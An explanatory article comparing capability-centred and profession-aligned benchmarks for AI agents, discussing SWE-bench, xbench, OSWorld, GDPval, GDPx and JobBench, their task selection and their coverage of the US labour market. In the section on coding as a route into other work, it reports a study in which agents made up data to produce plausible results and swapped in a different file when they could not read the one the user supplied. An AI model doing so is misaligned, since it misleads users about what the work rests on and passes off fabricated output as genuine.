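# Profession-aligned and capability-centred benchmarks for AI agents

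## What are capability-centred and profession-aligned benchmarks?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or code. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the results, so that people can compare agents. Developers build a capability-centred benchmark around a general skill, such as coding or operating a desktop computer, and pick tasks that current models do badly. For a profession-aligned benchmark, they start from the work of a particular occupation, such as recruitment, and score the results by what makes that work valuable.

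The distinction matters mainly because people use benchmark scores to infer how much of a job an agent could do. Advocates of profession-aligned testing think that passing 80% of a coding test is weak evidence that an agent could do most of a programmer's job. They think a test built from paid work would better measure economic value.

### The parts of a test

A model on its own cannot open a file or run a program. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out digital work, therefore defines an agent as a model together with the software that gives it context, tools, memory and a way to recover from errors. The survey calls this software a harness, and it is also commonly called a scaffold.

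A scaffold can be simple. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research organisation runs a well-known coding test, describes a loop in which the model takes one action, sees the output and a reminder of how much text it may still read and write, and then repeats. Its tools run commands and edit files. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded the scaffold, the token limits (which cap how much text the model may read and write) and the test environments. The scores of the models it re-ran rose significantly, so a benchmark score depends on the set-up as well as the model.

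The environment is everything the agent can interact with during the test, including files, software, websites and sometimes people. The task distribution is the kinds of tasks in the benchmark and how often each occurs.

A program can mark some of an agent's work, for example by checking whether code runs or whether a file contains the right number, but it cannot easily check whether a marketing plan is any good. For work like that, graders use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for marking each piece. The grader may be a person or a model judge, which is a language model that marks another model's output.

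O\*NET, a term from labour economics, is the US government's database of occupations and the tasks they involve. Benchmark designers can use it to connect test items to jobs, but the connection isn't automatic because engineers and economists describe work so differently. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts an engineer's "implement bubble sort", a standard exercise in putting a list in order, with an economist's standardised description, which would refer to writing and maintaining programs for purposes such as tracking inventory.

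### One task of each kind

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a coding benchmark, from real repairs to open-source software. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported problem and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each repair and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the model receives the problem report and the code from before the repair, and must produce a patch (a file of edits to that code). The patch succeeds if it applies cleanly and all the associated tests pass, including those that check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

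In one task, a user had reported that an extension for Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. A model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for such tasks edited the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on. A test that ran with the setting off failed, so the task counted as a failure without anyone having to read the patch.

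*xbench* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) includes an influencer marketing task in which the agent receives a client's brief for an air fryer with two baskets, due for launch in October. The client has $50,000 to spend in North America, 40% of it on YouTube and 30% each on TikTok and Instagram. The agent must find 15 suitable influencers, which leaves roughly $3,300 for each. They should post about food and health, review kitchen technology or publish air fryer buying guides. Their followers should include fitness enthusiasts, busy families, parents who care about their children's health and people who love party snacks.

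A model judge grades a list of 15 names against a rubric that draws on the influencers the client actually chose, because a unit test can't determine whether the list is right.

Both tasks began as real requests, but they differ in how success is judged. The Sphinx repair either passes its tests or fails them, while the quality of the list of influencers is a matter of degree and depends on what the client needs it for.

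### The four contrasts

Chen and colleagues draw the general distinction along four lines.

| | Capability-centred | Profession-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation direction | Scenarios in which existing models and systems fall short | Scenarios that offer large productivity gains and commercial value |
| Task distribution | Diverse tasks across many domains and types, for maximum variety | Real demands of domain experts, each with productivity or business value |
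| Environment | Often static or simulated, so that results are reproducible and comparable | As close as possible to the real workplace, with changing tools, websites or systems |
| Feedback mechanism | Task completion and correct metrics, at the risk of excluding tasks that are hard to score accurately | Scores aligned with key business indicators, with a model judge and professional rubrics where objective marking is hard |

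The two kinds of benchmark differ first in why they include a task. For a capability-centred benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues say that tasks must be hard enough to "stump existing models" and have answers that are easy to verify. A task that every model can do is no longer useful for this purpose. A profession-aligned designer doesn't have that reason to drop it, because people may still pay for easy work. Chen and colleagues want the difficulty of their tasks to match reality rather than rise with each generation of models.

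Choosing a test environment involves a tradeoff between repeatability and realism. When Epoch AI runs its coding test, it cuts off network access and deletes the project's later history, because a model could otherwise look up the human-written fix. This makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also takes away the internet, which few working programmers would accept. The agents in xbench search the live web, so the same task can give a different result a month later.

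The table comes from Chen and colleagues, who were proposing profession-aligned benchmarks. Its capability-centred column is their description of everyone else's work. Not all designers of capability-centred tests would accept that description. Jimenez and colleagues, for example, presented SWE-bench as a realistic setting that reflects how people use language models.

### Where xbench came from

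The investment firm HSG, or HongShan, built xbench with university researchers. TMTPost's *Sequoia China Launches xBench, a New AI Benchmarking Tool* (2025) reported the launch on 26 May 2025, using the firm's former name. A research paper accompanied the launch, though the posted version dates from June. It lists 18 universities, including Tsinghua, MIT and Oxford, and one of its two corresponding authors gives a HongShan address.

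HSG's *Introducing xbench* gives saturation as a motive for new benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates models. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the firm began testing the main models every month for its own use. In March 2023 it started writing private questions, which were simple at first ("What is the square root of a banana?"). Within 18 months the leading models' scores rose from 20–30% to 90–100%. HSG wrote harder questions in October 2024, and models reached near-perfect scores on those in about six months.

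In March 2025, when a third set of questions was due, HSG reconsidered the purpose of the exercise. It saw no reason to treat a task's difficulty for AI as a guide to its economic value. Coding has great economic value, and AI had become good at it very quickly, while carrying bricks on a building site remains nearly impossible for AI. Harder questions would still separate the models, but they would not help an investor judge which products were worth paying for. HSG also objected that scores on each new set of questions could not be compared with earlier scores.

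The argument about difficulty shows that a task's difficulty can be a poor guide to its value, but not that it usually is, or that a test built from a profession's tasks will track value any better. Profession-aligned tests can also saturate, since agents can get very good at tasks such as finding influencers. The difference is that HSG would welcome this. According to HSG's *Real-World Benchmarks for AI Agents*, the firm sets a target for performance and cost on each task, and stops making the task harder once an agent meets it.

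The design reflects an investor's interests. Chen and colleagues choose professions partly by market size, and prefer those in which the technology is mature enough to sell but the market is still open to new products. These criteria make sense for someone deciding where to invest, but a labour economist studying how AI will affect employment might well choose differently.

HSG also kept general tests in xbench, which has had two tracks from the start. The profession-aligned track opened with recruitment and marketing. The other, which the firm calls AGI Tracking (after artificial general intelligence), opened with ScienceQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and DeepSearch, which tests multi-step research on the Chinese internet. The firm has continued this second track. Its *xbench* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, includes a new DeepSearch set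 from October 2025.

The tracks are also meant to work in sequence. HSG describes the general track as the foundation, and reports that rapid gains on DeepSearch made tasks such as screening CVs and finding influencers look achievable. On that account, the firm used scores on a capability test to judge which professional tests were worth building. So even HSG, which coined the contrast, relies on capability scores for a rough forecast about professional work.

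### A matter of degree

The four contrasts are best read as scales, and a benchmark can sit at a different point on each. Chen and colleagues give coding as an example of the capability-centred approach when they introduce the contrast, but in their review of earlier work they put SWE-bench among the tests of particular trades that "also pursue a profession-aligned model". Both descriptions are defensible, because SWE-bench takes its tasks from programmers' real work but selects and marks them as a capability test would.

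xbench is not fully profession-aligned either. Its marketing test covers the search for influencers but leaves out price negotiation, because Chen and colleagues had no workable way to evaluate it. In their table, they criticise capability-centred benchmarks for excluding tasks that are hard to score.

Xu and colleagues sort benchmarks into four groups rather than two, based on where the tasks come from: experts' own designs, real requests (as in SWE-bench), interactive software environments, or professional activities and workspaces. They see a trade-off between control and realism across the groups, with experts' designs the most controlled and professional workspaces the most realistic.

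Two benchmarks show how much the scales can differ. The first is SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI built from freelance software jobs on the hiring site Upwork. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes a set of over 1,400 jobs for which clients paid more than $1 million in total. They range from small bug fixes to new features worth up to $32,000. In some tasks, the agent acts as a manager and chooses the best of several technical proposals.

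In evaluation direction, SWE-Lancer looks thoroughly profession-aligned, since somebody paid for every job in it. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), which is modelled on SWE-Lancer, notes that the benchmark reports results as money earned. Here it arguably goes further than xbench, whose designers estimate a task's value from an expert's time and salary. But its scoring is capability-centred. Automated tests, which experienced engineers checked three times, decide whether the code works, and a managerial choice counts as correct if it matches the original manager's. The environment is also closer to the capability-centred kind, because the jobs are already finished and no client is waiting for the result. SWE-Lancer therefore combines a profession-aligned choice of work with capability-style scoring, and neither label fully describes it.

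*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is nearly the reverse case. It has 369 tasks in which an agent operates a computer by mouse and keyboard, using real programs such as the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email client and the LibreOffice office suite. Many jobs involve software of this kind, but the tasks came from forums, tutorials and the researchers' own experience, and are not based on any occupation. A typical check is whether the agent has deleted Amazon's cookies from the browser.

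The task categories are also based on software. *Agent S* (2024), which introduced an agent and tested it on OSWorld, groups some tasks under the label "Professional", which refers to a code editor and an image editor rather than a profession.

The environment is harder to classify. The applications are real and unmodified, which fits the profession-aligned column. But *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that each task has the same starting state, goal and checking script on every run. OSWorld is therefore a capability-centred benchmark with unusually realistic software, and its scores have followed the pattern that worried HSG. In 2024 the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, against about 72% for humans. By mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a revised version.

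*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor by XLANG Lab and collaborators, is closer to professional work but not fully aligned with it. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the original. In one task, the agent files an expense claim, for which it has to pick the right amount out of messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and react to a new message that arrives while it works. Claude Opus 4.8 again did best, but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in full.

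These are recognisable office tasks, and *OSWorld 2.0* sorts them into seven professional domains. But practitioners supplied few of them. About 90% came from trained annotators, who learned each field from YouTube tutorials, official documentation and time spent with the software. The stated aim is still to measure computer use. *OSWorld 2.0* is therefore close to the profession-aligned end in its environment, but its choice of what to measure has hardly moved in that direction.

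## Which work should agents be tested on?

The case for choosing test tasks by profession starts from the claim that existing benchmarks miss most of the work that employers pay for. If so, agents could get much better at benchmarks without anyone learning much about how well they do most jobs. In 2026 two groups compared benchmarks with the whole US labour market, and both found large gaps, although their size depends heavily on what one counts.

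Designers of profession-aligned benchmarks have to decide which professions to test. They have proposed several rules for choosing, which can rank the same three professions differently.

### How much paid work do benchmarks cover?

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks to the occupations in O\*NET. They included only benchmarks that place the agent in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and have at least some tasks that correspond to real work.

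The researchers drew two classifications of work from O\*NET. One sorts work by field, dividing it into 23 job families, such as management or legal work, and then into occupations and tasks. The other sorts it into 41 activities that occur in many jobs, such as getting information. A language model, GPT-5, then labelled each benchmark task with every field and activity it belonged to, so a single task could count towards several fields.

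Matching every task would have been expensive, and many tasks within a benchmark are similar. For the larger benchmarks, the researchers therefore drew tasks five at a time and stopped once new batches added almost no new fields or activities. This left 10,288 tasks, with about 300 each from most of the larger benchmarks.

The paper gives two accounts of how people checked the model's labels. In the main text, two people reviewed 90 random tasks, and agreement was 90.9% for fields and 89.3% for activities. In the appendix, three graduate students graded 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model on 92% of fields and 93% of activities. On either account, close to one label in ten was doubtful. That is too few to explain a large lead for computing, but it is large compared with the share of fields that have only about 1% of the examples. The students also graded labels the model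 had already supplied, which probably made agreement more likely than if they had labelled the tasks themselves.

Computing and mathematics, which here means mostly programming, dominates the benchmarks but accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Other work done largely on computers is barely covered. Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management work as digital, but management has only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and has 0.3% of the examples, while architecture and engineering is 71% digital and has 0.7%.

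Benchmarks also cover work activities unevenly. Their tasks mostly involve getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the researchers weight each activity by its importance in each job. Most jobs involve dealing with other people, but the benchmarks barely test this.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience". Researchers build benchmarks for work where they can easily write down the task and check the answer, such as programming.

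*Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* gives raw figures for three of the fields. The last column below shows total pay divided by the number of examples.

| Field | Benchmark examples | US workers | Total annual pay | Pay per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 8,622 | 5.2 million | $564 billion | $65 million |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | $870 billion | $273 million |
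| Management | 676 | 11.0 million | $1,326 billion | $1,962 million |

These figures don't match the paper's percentages. Wang and colleagues count 19,179 examples (more than the number of tasks, because one task can belong to several fields), and 676 of those would be 3.5%, not 1.4%. The 5.2 million people are a little over 3% of US employees, not 7.6%. It is unclear why the figures differ, but both sources show the same pattern. Computing has at least twelve times as many examples as management and, on the article's figures, about half as many workers.

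The other study is Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026. Mercor recruits professionals to write and grade tasks for AI developers, so it stands to gain if people want more professional benchmarks. For the study, it chose 29 benchmarks that were agentic, economically realistic and not yet saturated, and capped the number from any one job family so that software tests would not dominate. A language model then tagged each benchmark prompt with the O\*NET tasks it resembled. Mercor compared the model's tags with those of human experts, though only on its own benchmarks.

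Mercor treats an O\*NET task as covered if at least five prompts match it. By that standard, the 29 benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Only 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task, and six of the 22 job families have none. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

The figure of 208 occupations overstates coverage in one respect, because an occupation counts even if benchmarks cover only one of its listed tasks, and lawyer, for example, has 22. In other respects, Mercor's figures make coverage look worse than it is. As the company points out, any incomplete list of benchmarks understates coverage, and leaving out saturated benchmarks removes tests of work that agents already do well. The 90% also includes hours of physical work that no test of a computer-based agent could cover, so it overstates how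 much the designers of such tests have neglected.

Wang and colleagues think that economic value has had little influence on what people test, but Mercor concludes that developers are starting with the largest labour markets. Mercor found that an O\*NET task is more likely to be covered if it belongs to an occupation with a large total wage bill. For example, lawyers' tasks are well covered, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks are barely covered, although AI could affect both groups to a similar degree.

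Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of benchmarks. Wang and colleagues included tests of online shopping, travel planning and phone use, whereas Mercor picked benchmarks for their economic relevance. Most agent benchmarks may well cover tasks that are convenient to test, while the minority built around work focus on economically valuable tasks.

Wider surveys of benchmarks find gaps in similar places. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigns 452 public benchmarks, many of which don't test agents, to O\*NET's 41 activities. Seventeen activities, all physical or managerial, have no benchmark. Coverage of the rest can be thin. For example, "Developing objectives and strategies" has two benchmarks, one of which is a bar exam.

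### Problems with counting examples

The studies are good evidence that benchmarks neglect some fields almost entirely. They are weaker evidence about how effort compares across fields, because counting examples gives a two-minute task the same weight as a day's work.

Wang and colleagues' sample looks very different when measured in hours of human work instead of number of tasks. It includes 390 tasks from OSWorld, which take a person about two minutes each, and 220 from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, whose tasks take an expert seven hours on average (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). OSWorld has nearly twice as many tasks, but they come to about 13 hours of work, compared with about 1,540 for GDPval. GDPval covers the work of lawyers, managers and administrators, so counting by hours would probably make those fields look less neglected.

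It is unclear why the number of test tasks should be proportional to employment. A benchmark estimates the share of tasks that an agent can do, and the precision of that estimate depends on the number of tasks tested, not the number of workers. If an agent passes about half of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is √(0.25/*n*). With 100 tasks, that is five percentage points, whether the profession employs 50,000 people or five million. Management therefore doesn't need twice as many test tasks as computing for an equally precise estimate, even though it has twice as many workers.

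Each field needs enough tasks, and those tasks need to represent its work. The article's 676 management examples would be plenty if they formed one representative sample. Legal work's 0.3% share comes to fewer than 60 examples, which have to represent everything from drafting contracts to running a court office, and different benchmarks may score them differently. The complaint about coverage is therefore strongest for fields with very few examples, and much weaker as a complaint that the proportions are wrong.

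The 88% figure for management also needs care. To calculate it, Wang and colleagues had a language model label each task in O\*NET as either mainly digital or mainly physical, with no third option. Persuading a colleague or settling a dispute between two teams isn't physical work, so the model may well have labelled it digital, but an agent can't do it just by operating a computer. Some of the examples missing for management may be missing because nobody yet knows how to test that work.

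### Coding as a route into other work

Programming might deserve more than its share of benchmarks, even if it has too many now, because an agent that can write software can do other jobs with it. Wang and colleagues concede this but add that general programming tests don't capture the particular demands of other fields. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* calls software engineering an "incubator" for agents in other kinds of work.

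*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author, provides some direct evidence for the idea. It compared 48 human workers with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks covering data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers recorded each worker's mouse clicks, keystrokes and screen, then grouped the humans' and agents' actions into steps to compare how they worked.

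The agents wrote programs to do essentially all of the tasks, including design tasks, which people did visually. They did this even when they had tools for clicking and typing in ordinary applications. They were at least 88% faster than the humans, and their work cost at least 90% less.

But the agents' work was worse. They sometimes made up data to produce a plausible result. When they couldn't read a file the user had supplied, some found a different one instead. A test of whether code runs might not catch either problem, because a program can run on invented numbers.

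The overlap between coding and other work is a reason to keep testing agents on coding, but it doesn't justify testing them on coding alone. An agent may use the same method in accounting as in programming and still fail for reasons specific to accounting.

### Rules for choosing professions

xbench's rule starts from a formula. According to Chen and colleagues, the value that agents provide in a field is a product of three things:

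value = technological maturity × value of a single task × total demand for such tasks

Maturity means how well agents can already do the work. A benchmark can measure only maturity, so the designers use market size for the rest of the formula. They also prefer fields of moderate maturity, where agents are good enough to sell but the market is still open. This preference is not part of the formula and can conflict with it, because in the formula more maturity always means more value.

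Market size also depends on where the designer draws a field's boundary, so a field can move a long way up or down the list. Chen and colleagues cite a global recruitment market of about $700 billion, but the external recruitment that their headhunting tasks come from was worth about $11.9 billion in 2024, nearly 60 times less.

After choosing a profession, Chen and colleagues ask experts how they spend their working week, then sort the tasks by whether an agent could do them and whether a grader could score the result. In recruitment, screening CVs passes both tests. Career guidance fails the second because the designers had no way to score it, and interviewing candidates fails both. The benchmark therefore covers the searchable part of a headhunter's job and leaves out much of what they regard as a senior recruiter's skill.

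GDPval selects occupations using national statistics. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each. They used GPT-4o to classify tasks as digital or not, and counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by frequency, importance and relevance. This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

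Choosing sectors first and occupations second leads to some odd inclusions. Real estate contributes 13.8% of GDP, more than any other sector on the list, but its five chosen occupations earn only $62 billion in total, and the fifth, concierges, earns $1.8 billion. Professional, scientific and technical services contribute 8.1% of GDP, but the five occupations chosen there earn $741 billion, and the fifth, project management specialists, earns $109 billion. An occupation in that sector could therefore earn $100 billion and still miss the list.

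A sector with a large GDP may not contain much work for an agent to do, because GDP includes rent and profit as well as pay. In real estate, most of the sector's GDP is rent.

GDPval also has 30 tasks for each occupation, so concierges count as much towards an average score as registered nurses, who together earn about 180 times as much. The average score therefore doesn't measure the share of GDP, or of wages, that an agent could earn.

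In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) aim for broad coverage rather than ranking industries by economic value. They start from O\*NET and the federal classification of occupations, group occupations that use similar software, drop sectors whose core work isn't digital, and try to collect tasks for every remaining category. This gives 55 subfields in 13 industry groups. The 16 earlier benchmarks they sorted into the same subfields left 13 of the 55 uncovered. The comparison somewhat favours their own benchmark, since they drew the categories themselves and then collected tasks to fill them.

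Broad coverage can reveal that agents are unexpectedly good or bad at work that no ranking would have put near the top. But *ORQA* (2026), which proposes a way of testing occupational knowledge, points out that having experts write tasks becomes expensive across hundreds of occupations. Broad coverage also doesn't show which work matters most. A user who wants a single figure for the economy has to decide how much each subfield should count, which raises the question of value again.

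Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), writing for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *GDPx* that it is a mistake to build a general benchmark around shares of GDP or O\*NET occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can use the strongest models very profitably, not from the economy as a whole. They therefore think that anyone who wants to track frontier models should test them where they will matter most.

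SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* accordingly has 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners in just 11 fields. The fields are chip design, hardware design, software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, quantitative trading, law, alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI). Kan and colleagues deliberately leave out insurance, government and real estate, although the last two make up a quarter of US GDP.

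The premise about revenue is a forecast, which Kan and colleagues present as a belief, and it may well be right. But the revenue of AI companies is not the same as the benefit to the economy. If a cheap model saved each of America's 18 million office workers an hour a week, the benefit would be large, but competition might leave the makers of such models with little revenue, and the change would not show up in GDPx. Kan and colleagues limit their advice to people who want to track frontier models. Their argument is not a reason to prefer their 11 fields for predicting what will happen to ordinary office jobs.

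GDPx is also less profession-aligned than its choice of fields suggests. Its designers choose fields for their value, but within those fields they look for tasks that the best models usually fail, as capability-centred designers do. In finance and law the tasks are so hard that nearly every model scores zero. A law firm learns little from those scores about whether an agent can handle its routine contracts.

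In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object to selecting work by economic value alone, because doing so treats the agent as a replacement for the worker. They use a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. They kept occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked them by total pay and chose 35. Within each occupation, they used only duties that also scored above 3 and that they could turn into digital tasks with checkable answers.

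Choosing tasks by what workers want help with can change the test even within one occupation. Reporters most want help checking facts against sources, so JobBench includes a task in which the agent compares several years of water-quality data with official guidance. In the GDPval task that Li and colleagues use for comparison, the agent edits a story from sources that somebody has already gathered.

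JobBench's rule should be a good guide to products that workers would welcome, but it is a poor guide to job losses because employers may automate duties that workers would rather keep. Economic value still matters under the rule, since total pay decides which of the eligible occupations are included.

Another option is to test agents on the work people already use AI for. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) does this by matching real conversations with AI to O\*NET tasks. It also tests agents separately, because people's use of AI for a task doesn't show that AI does it reliably. Choosing tasks by current use also misses work that nobody has yet thought of giving to an agent.

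### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how far the rules can diverge. A benchmark designer has to choose among insurance claims handlers, recruiters and chip designers, who all do mainly digital work. Maturity is the share of a profession's tasks that agents can already do acceptably.

| | Claims handlers | Recruiters | Chip designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 600,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
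| Average pay | $50,000 | $70,000 | $180,000 |
| Total pay | $30 billion | $14 billion | $9 billion |
| Tasks per year | 300 million | 14 million | 5 million |
| Value per task | $100 | $1,000 | $1,800 |
| Maturity | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Sector's share of GDP | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| Yearly gain from using a frontier model instead of a cheap one | $1 billion | $2 billion | $20 billion |

xbench's formula multiplies maturity, value per task and number of tasks. For claims handlers that gives 0.9 × $100 × 300 million, or $27 billion. Recruiters come to $7 billion and chip designers to $0.9 billion. On the formula alone, the designer should start with claims handlers.

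The preference for middling maturity changes the answer to the recruiters' work. Agents already do 90% of the claims work, so the market is probably crowded, and they can do only 10% of the chip designers' work, so there is little to sell. Chen and colleagues don't say how strong the preference should be, so the benchmark designer has to judge when it outweighs a fourfold difference in value.

GDPval's rule excludes recruiters because their sector contributes less than 5% of GDP. Claims handlers and chip designers pass that test, but each occupation must also be among the five digital occupations with the highest total pay in its sector. Other things being equal, claims handlers are more likely to qualify, because their total pay is more than three times that of chip designers.

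A designer who follows Sun and colleagues would include all three and have no reason to rank them.

GDPx has no published formula, but the last row of the table is a fair reading of its argument. Chip designers come first by a wide margin, and claims handlers come last because a cheap model already does most of their work. The $20 billion gain is more than twice the chip designers' total pay, which is possible because a better chip can be worth far more than the hours spent designing it. A rule based on pay misses this kind of value, which is the best reason to take Kan and colleagues' objection seriously.

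If agents became good at recruitment next year, xbench's rule would favour other work, even though recruitment would be worth as much as before. GDPval's rule would select the same occupations until the labour market changed, so it is better suited to following one set of occupations over time. xbench's rule is better suited to finding the next product.

### Low-paid work

If employers halved the claims handlers' pay, their total pay would fall from $30 billion to $15 billion and the value of each task from $100 to $50, so they might rank lower by pay or by xbench's formula. Yet the work would be the same, and an agent would save just as many hours. Any rule that measures value by pay gives less weight to work simply because employers pay less for it.

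Low pay doesn't keep an occupation out of GDPval if enough people do the job. GDPval includes customer service representatives, whose pay totals $124 billion. It is more likely to leave out an occupation because the occupation is small, its sector is small or the work is physical. It has no teachers, for example. Mercor finds that benchmarks neglect the many smaller office jobs with middling pay, and Wang and colleagues say benchmarks also neglect personal care and service, where pay is low and most of the work is done by hand.

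Benchmarks could weight work by hours rather than pay, as Mercor does when it estimates how much of the working week benchmarks cover. An hour of a care assistant's time would then count as much as an hour of a lawyer's. But a benchmark weighted this way would consist largely of physical tasks that a computer-based agent can't attempt.

A more practical remedy is to drop the cut-off for digital work. GDPval's 60% threshold excludes an occupation in which 40% of the work is digital, even if its three million workers do as much digital work as 1.2 million people in a fully digital occupation. Much of that work may be records, schedules and messages, which agents could plausibly handle. In their survey of the labour market, Wang and colleagues instead multiply each occupation's employment by its digital share. A benchmark designer could do the same, and would then have a reason to test the paperwork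 in mostly manual jobs.

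## Where do the tasks come from?

SWE-bench could take its tasks from public records of past software repairs, but most professions don't keep public records. Headhunters' searches and marketing agencies' client briefs are kept in private files, and many conversations leave no record. Benchmarks for these professions therefore depend on what firms will share, what freelancers will sell or what experts can write down. Each of these sources favours some parts of a job over others.

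### How xbench turns a job into a test

Chen and colleagues used their interviews about the working week to list the kinds of work in a job, and the experts rated how much each kind matters. The researchers then applied their two tests, feasibility for AI and ease of scoring, to ten kinds of work in recruitment and twelve in influencer marketing.

| | Recruitment | Influencer marketing |
|---|---|---|
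| AI can do it and a grader can score it | Breaking down a job description; working out where suitable candidates are; searching for people; mapping relationships between people; completing a candidate's history; screening CVs | Analysing the client's needs; finding influencers; filtering them; predicting their traffic; reviewing videos; adjusting strategy |
| AI can do it but a grader can't score it | Gathering information by cold call; career guidance | Writing advertising copy; producing videos; monitoring how an advert spreads |
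| AI can't do it but a grader could score it | Working out a company's internal structure | None |
| AI can't do it and a grader can't score it | Interviewing | Business communication with clients; negotiating the plan; negotiating the price |

The researchers thought AI couldn't describe a company's internal structure, but a grader could mark an attempt because the structure is a matter of fact. They thought AI could make cold calls, but had no clear standard for a good one. Chen and colleagues say work that is beyond AI and also lacks a clear grading standard often involves complicated real-world interactions and a long wait before the outcome is known.

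The last step is to collect tasks. Chen and colleagues want these to accumulate from a firm's current business rather than be invented for the benchmark. They label each task as static or dynamic, because some answers go out of date. An influencer who suited a client in May may have stopped posting by August, so the designers have to keep replacing marketing tasks. They also record how long a human expert needs for each task.

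### The recruitment tasks

Six kinds of recruitment work pass both tests, but only three of them became task types. Between them, these have 50 tasks.

Company mapping makes up 22 of the 50 tasks. The agent receives a job description and names the companies, teams or schools where suitable candidates are likely to be. In one task, the employer wants an influencer marketing specialist for an AI product aimed at fans of animation, comics and games. The headhunter's model answer includes specialist agencies and the marketing divisions of social media platforms.

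In another 13 tasks, the agent receives a person's name and part of their history and has to fill in the rest. For a software developer, the agent might be given his current employer and his degree. A model judge then checks whether the completed profile contains the answers to prepared questions, such as what the developer achieved in that job.

The other 15 tasks require the agent to find people who meet a set of constraints. For example, it has to find a general manager who has run a company in a particular industry in mainland China. The company must have done its own research, not just distributed foreign products. The agent doesn't know in advance how many people fit.

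Headhunters need more than 40 minutes for 19 of the 50 tasks, 20 to 40 minutes for 17, and less than 20 minutes for the remaining 14. The researchers confirmed that public information is enough to solve all of them.

The tasks come from real cases, but more than half of them are partly artificial. For tasks that involve finding a person, an annotator starts with the target and adds constraints until they lead to that person. For tasks about someone's history, an annotator puts half of the person's public record in the question and keeps the other half for marking. Both methods guarantee that an answer exists and is online. A headhunter on a real search has neither guarantee and sometimes has to tell the client that nobody fits.

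### The marketing tasks

In influencer marketing, six of the twelve kinds of work pass both tests, and the benchmark covers one of them, the search for influencers. (Adjusting strategy passes both tests in Chen and colleagues' table, but elsewhere they list it among the kinds of work they can't yet evaluate, because the results come late and keep changing.)

The 50 tasks come from marketing companies' past campaigns. For each campaign, the companies supplied the client's brief, the list of influencers their staff had recommended, and the 2 to 30 who were finally chosen. Staff needed up to half an hour for 18 of the tasks, between half an hour and two hours for 21, and more than two hours for 11.

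A great advantage of past campaigns is that a paying client made the final choice. But clients chose from lists the staff had drawn up, so the record doesn't show whether they would have preferred somebody the staff had missed. The researchers also replaced company and product names with general descriptions to protect the clients, so an agent working for "X Brand" can't look up the brand's earlier campaigns, as a marketer normally would.

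The mix of tasks also depends on who supplied them. Apps account for 34 of the 50 campaigns, while games and online shops have eight each. This may reflect the client lists of the firms that took part more than influencer marketing in general. By Chen and colleagues' figures, influencer marketing is worth about $35 billion of a $650 billion online marketing industry, so a high score on xbench's marketing benchmark is evidence about one kind of work in about 5% of the industry. Most of the rest is performance advertising, in which the advertiser pays for results such as clicks.

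### What the filter removes

The two tests together remove interviews, negotiation and most contact with clients. Some of this work was never on the list. For instance, Chen and colleagues name salary negotiation among the skills of a senior recruiter but don't include it in their ten kinds of recruitment work. They explain that they are leaving such skills out for now because nobody yet has an automated way to test live communication with the outside world.

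As a result, much of the job is untested. Chen and colleagues estimate that recruiters spend more than half their time gathering information, so the untested remainder could be close to half.

The designers removed some of the work because they judged that AI couldn't do it, which makes the scores misleading as a measure of the whole job. Leaving out work at random would only have made them less precise. Suppose the tested work fills 60% of a recruiter's week and an agent can do 80% of it. The agent could do 80% of the whole job if it were equally good at the untested work, but only 48% if it could do none of the untested work. The true figure is probably well below 80%, because the untested work includes the tasks judged too hard for AI.

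In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 led both of xbench's professional benchmarks, scoring 78.5 out of 100 on recruitment and 50.8 on marketing. The recruitment score is good evidence that agents could help with a headhunter's searches, but it's easy to misread as a score for recruitment as a whole.

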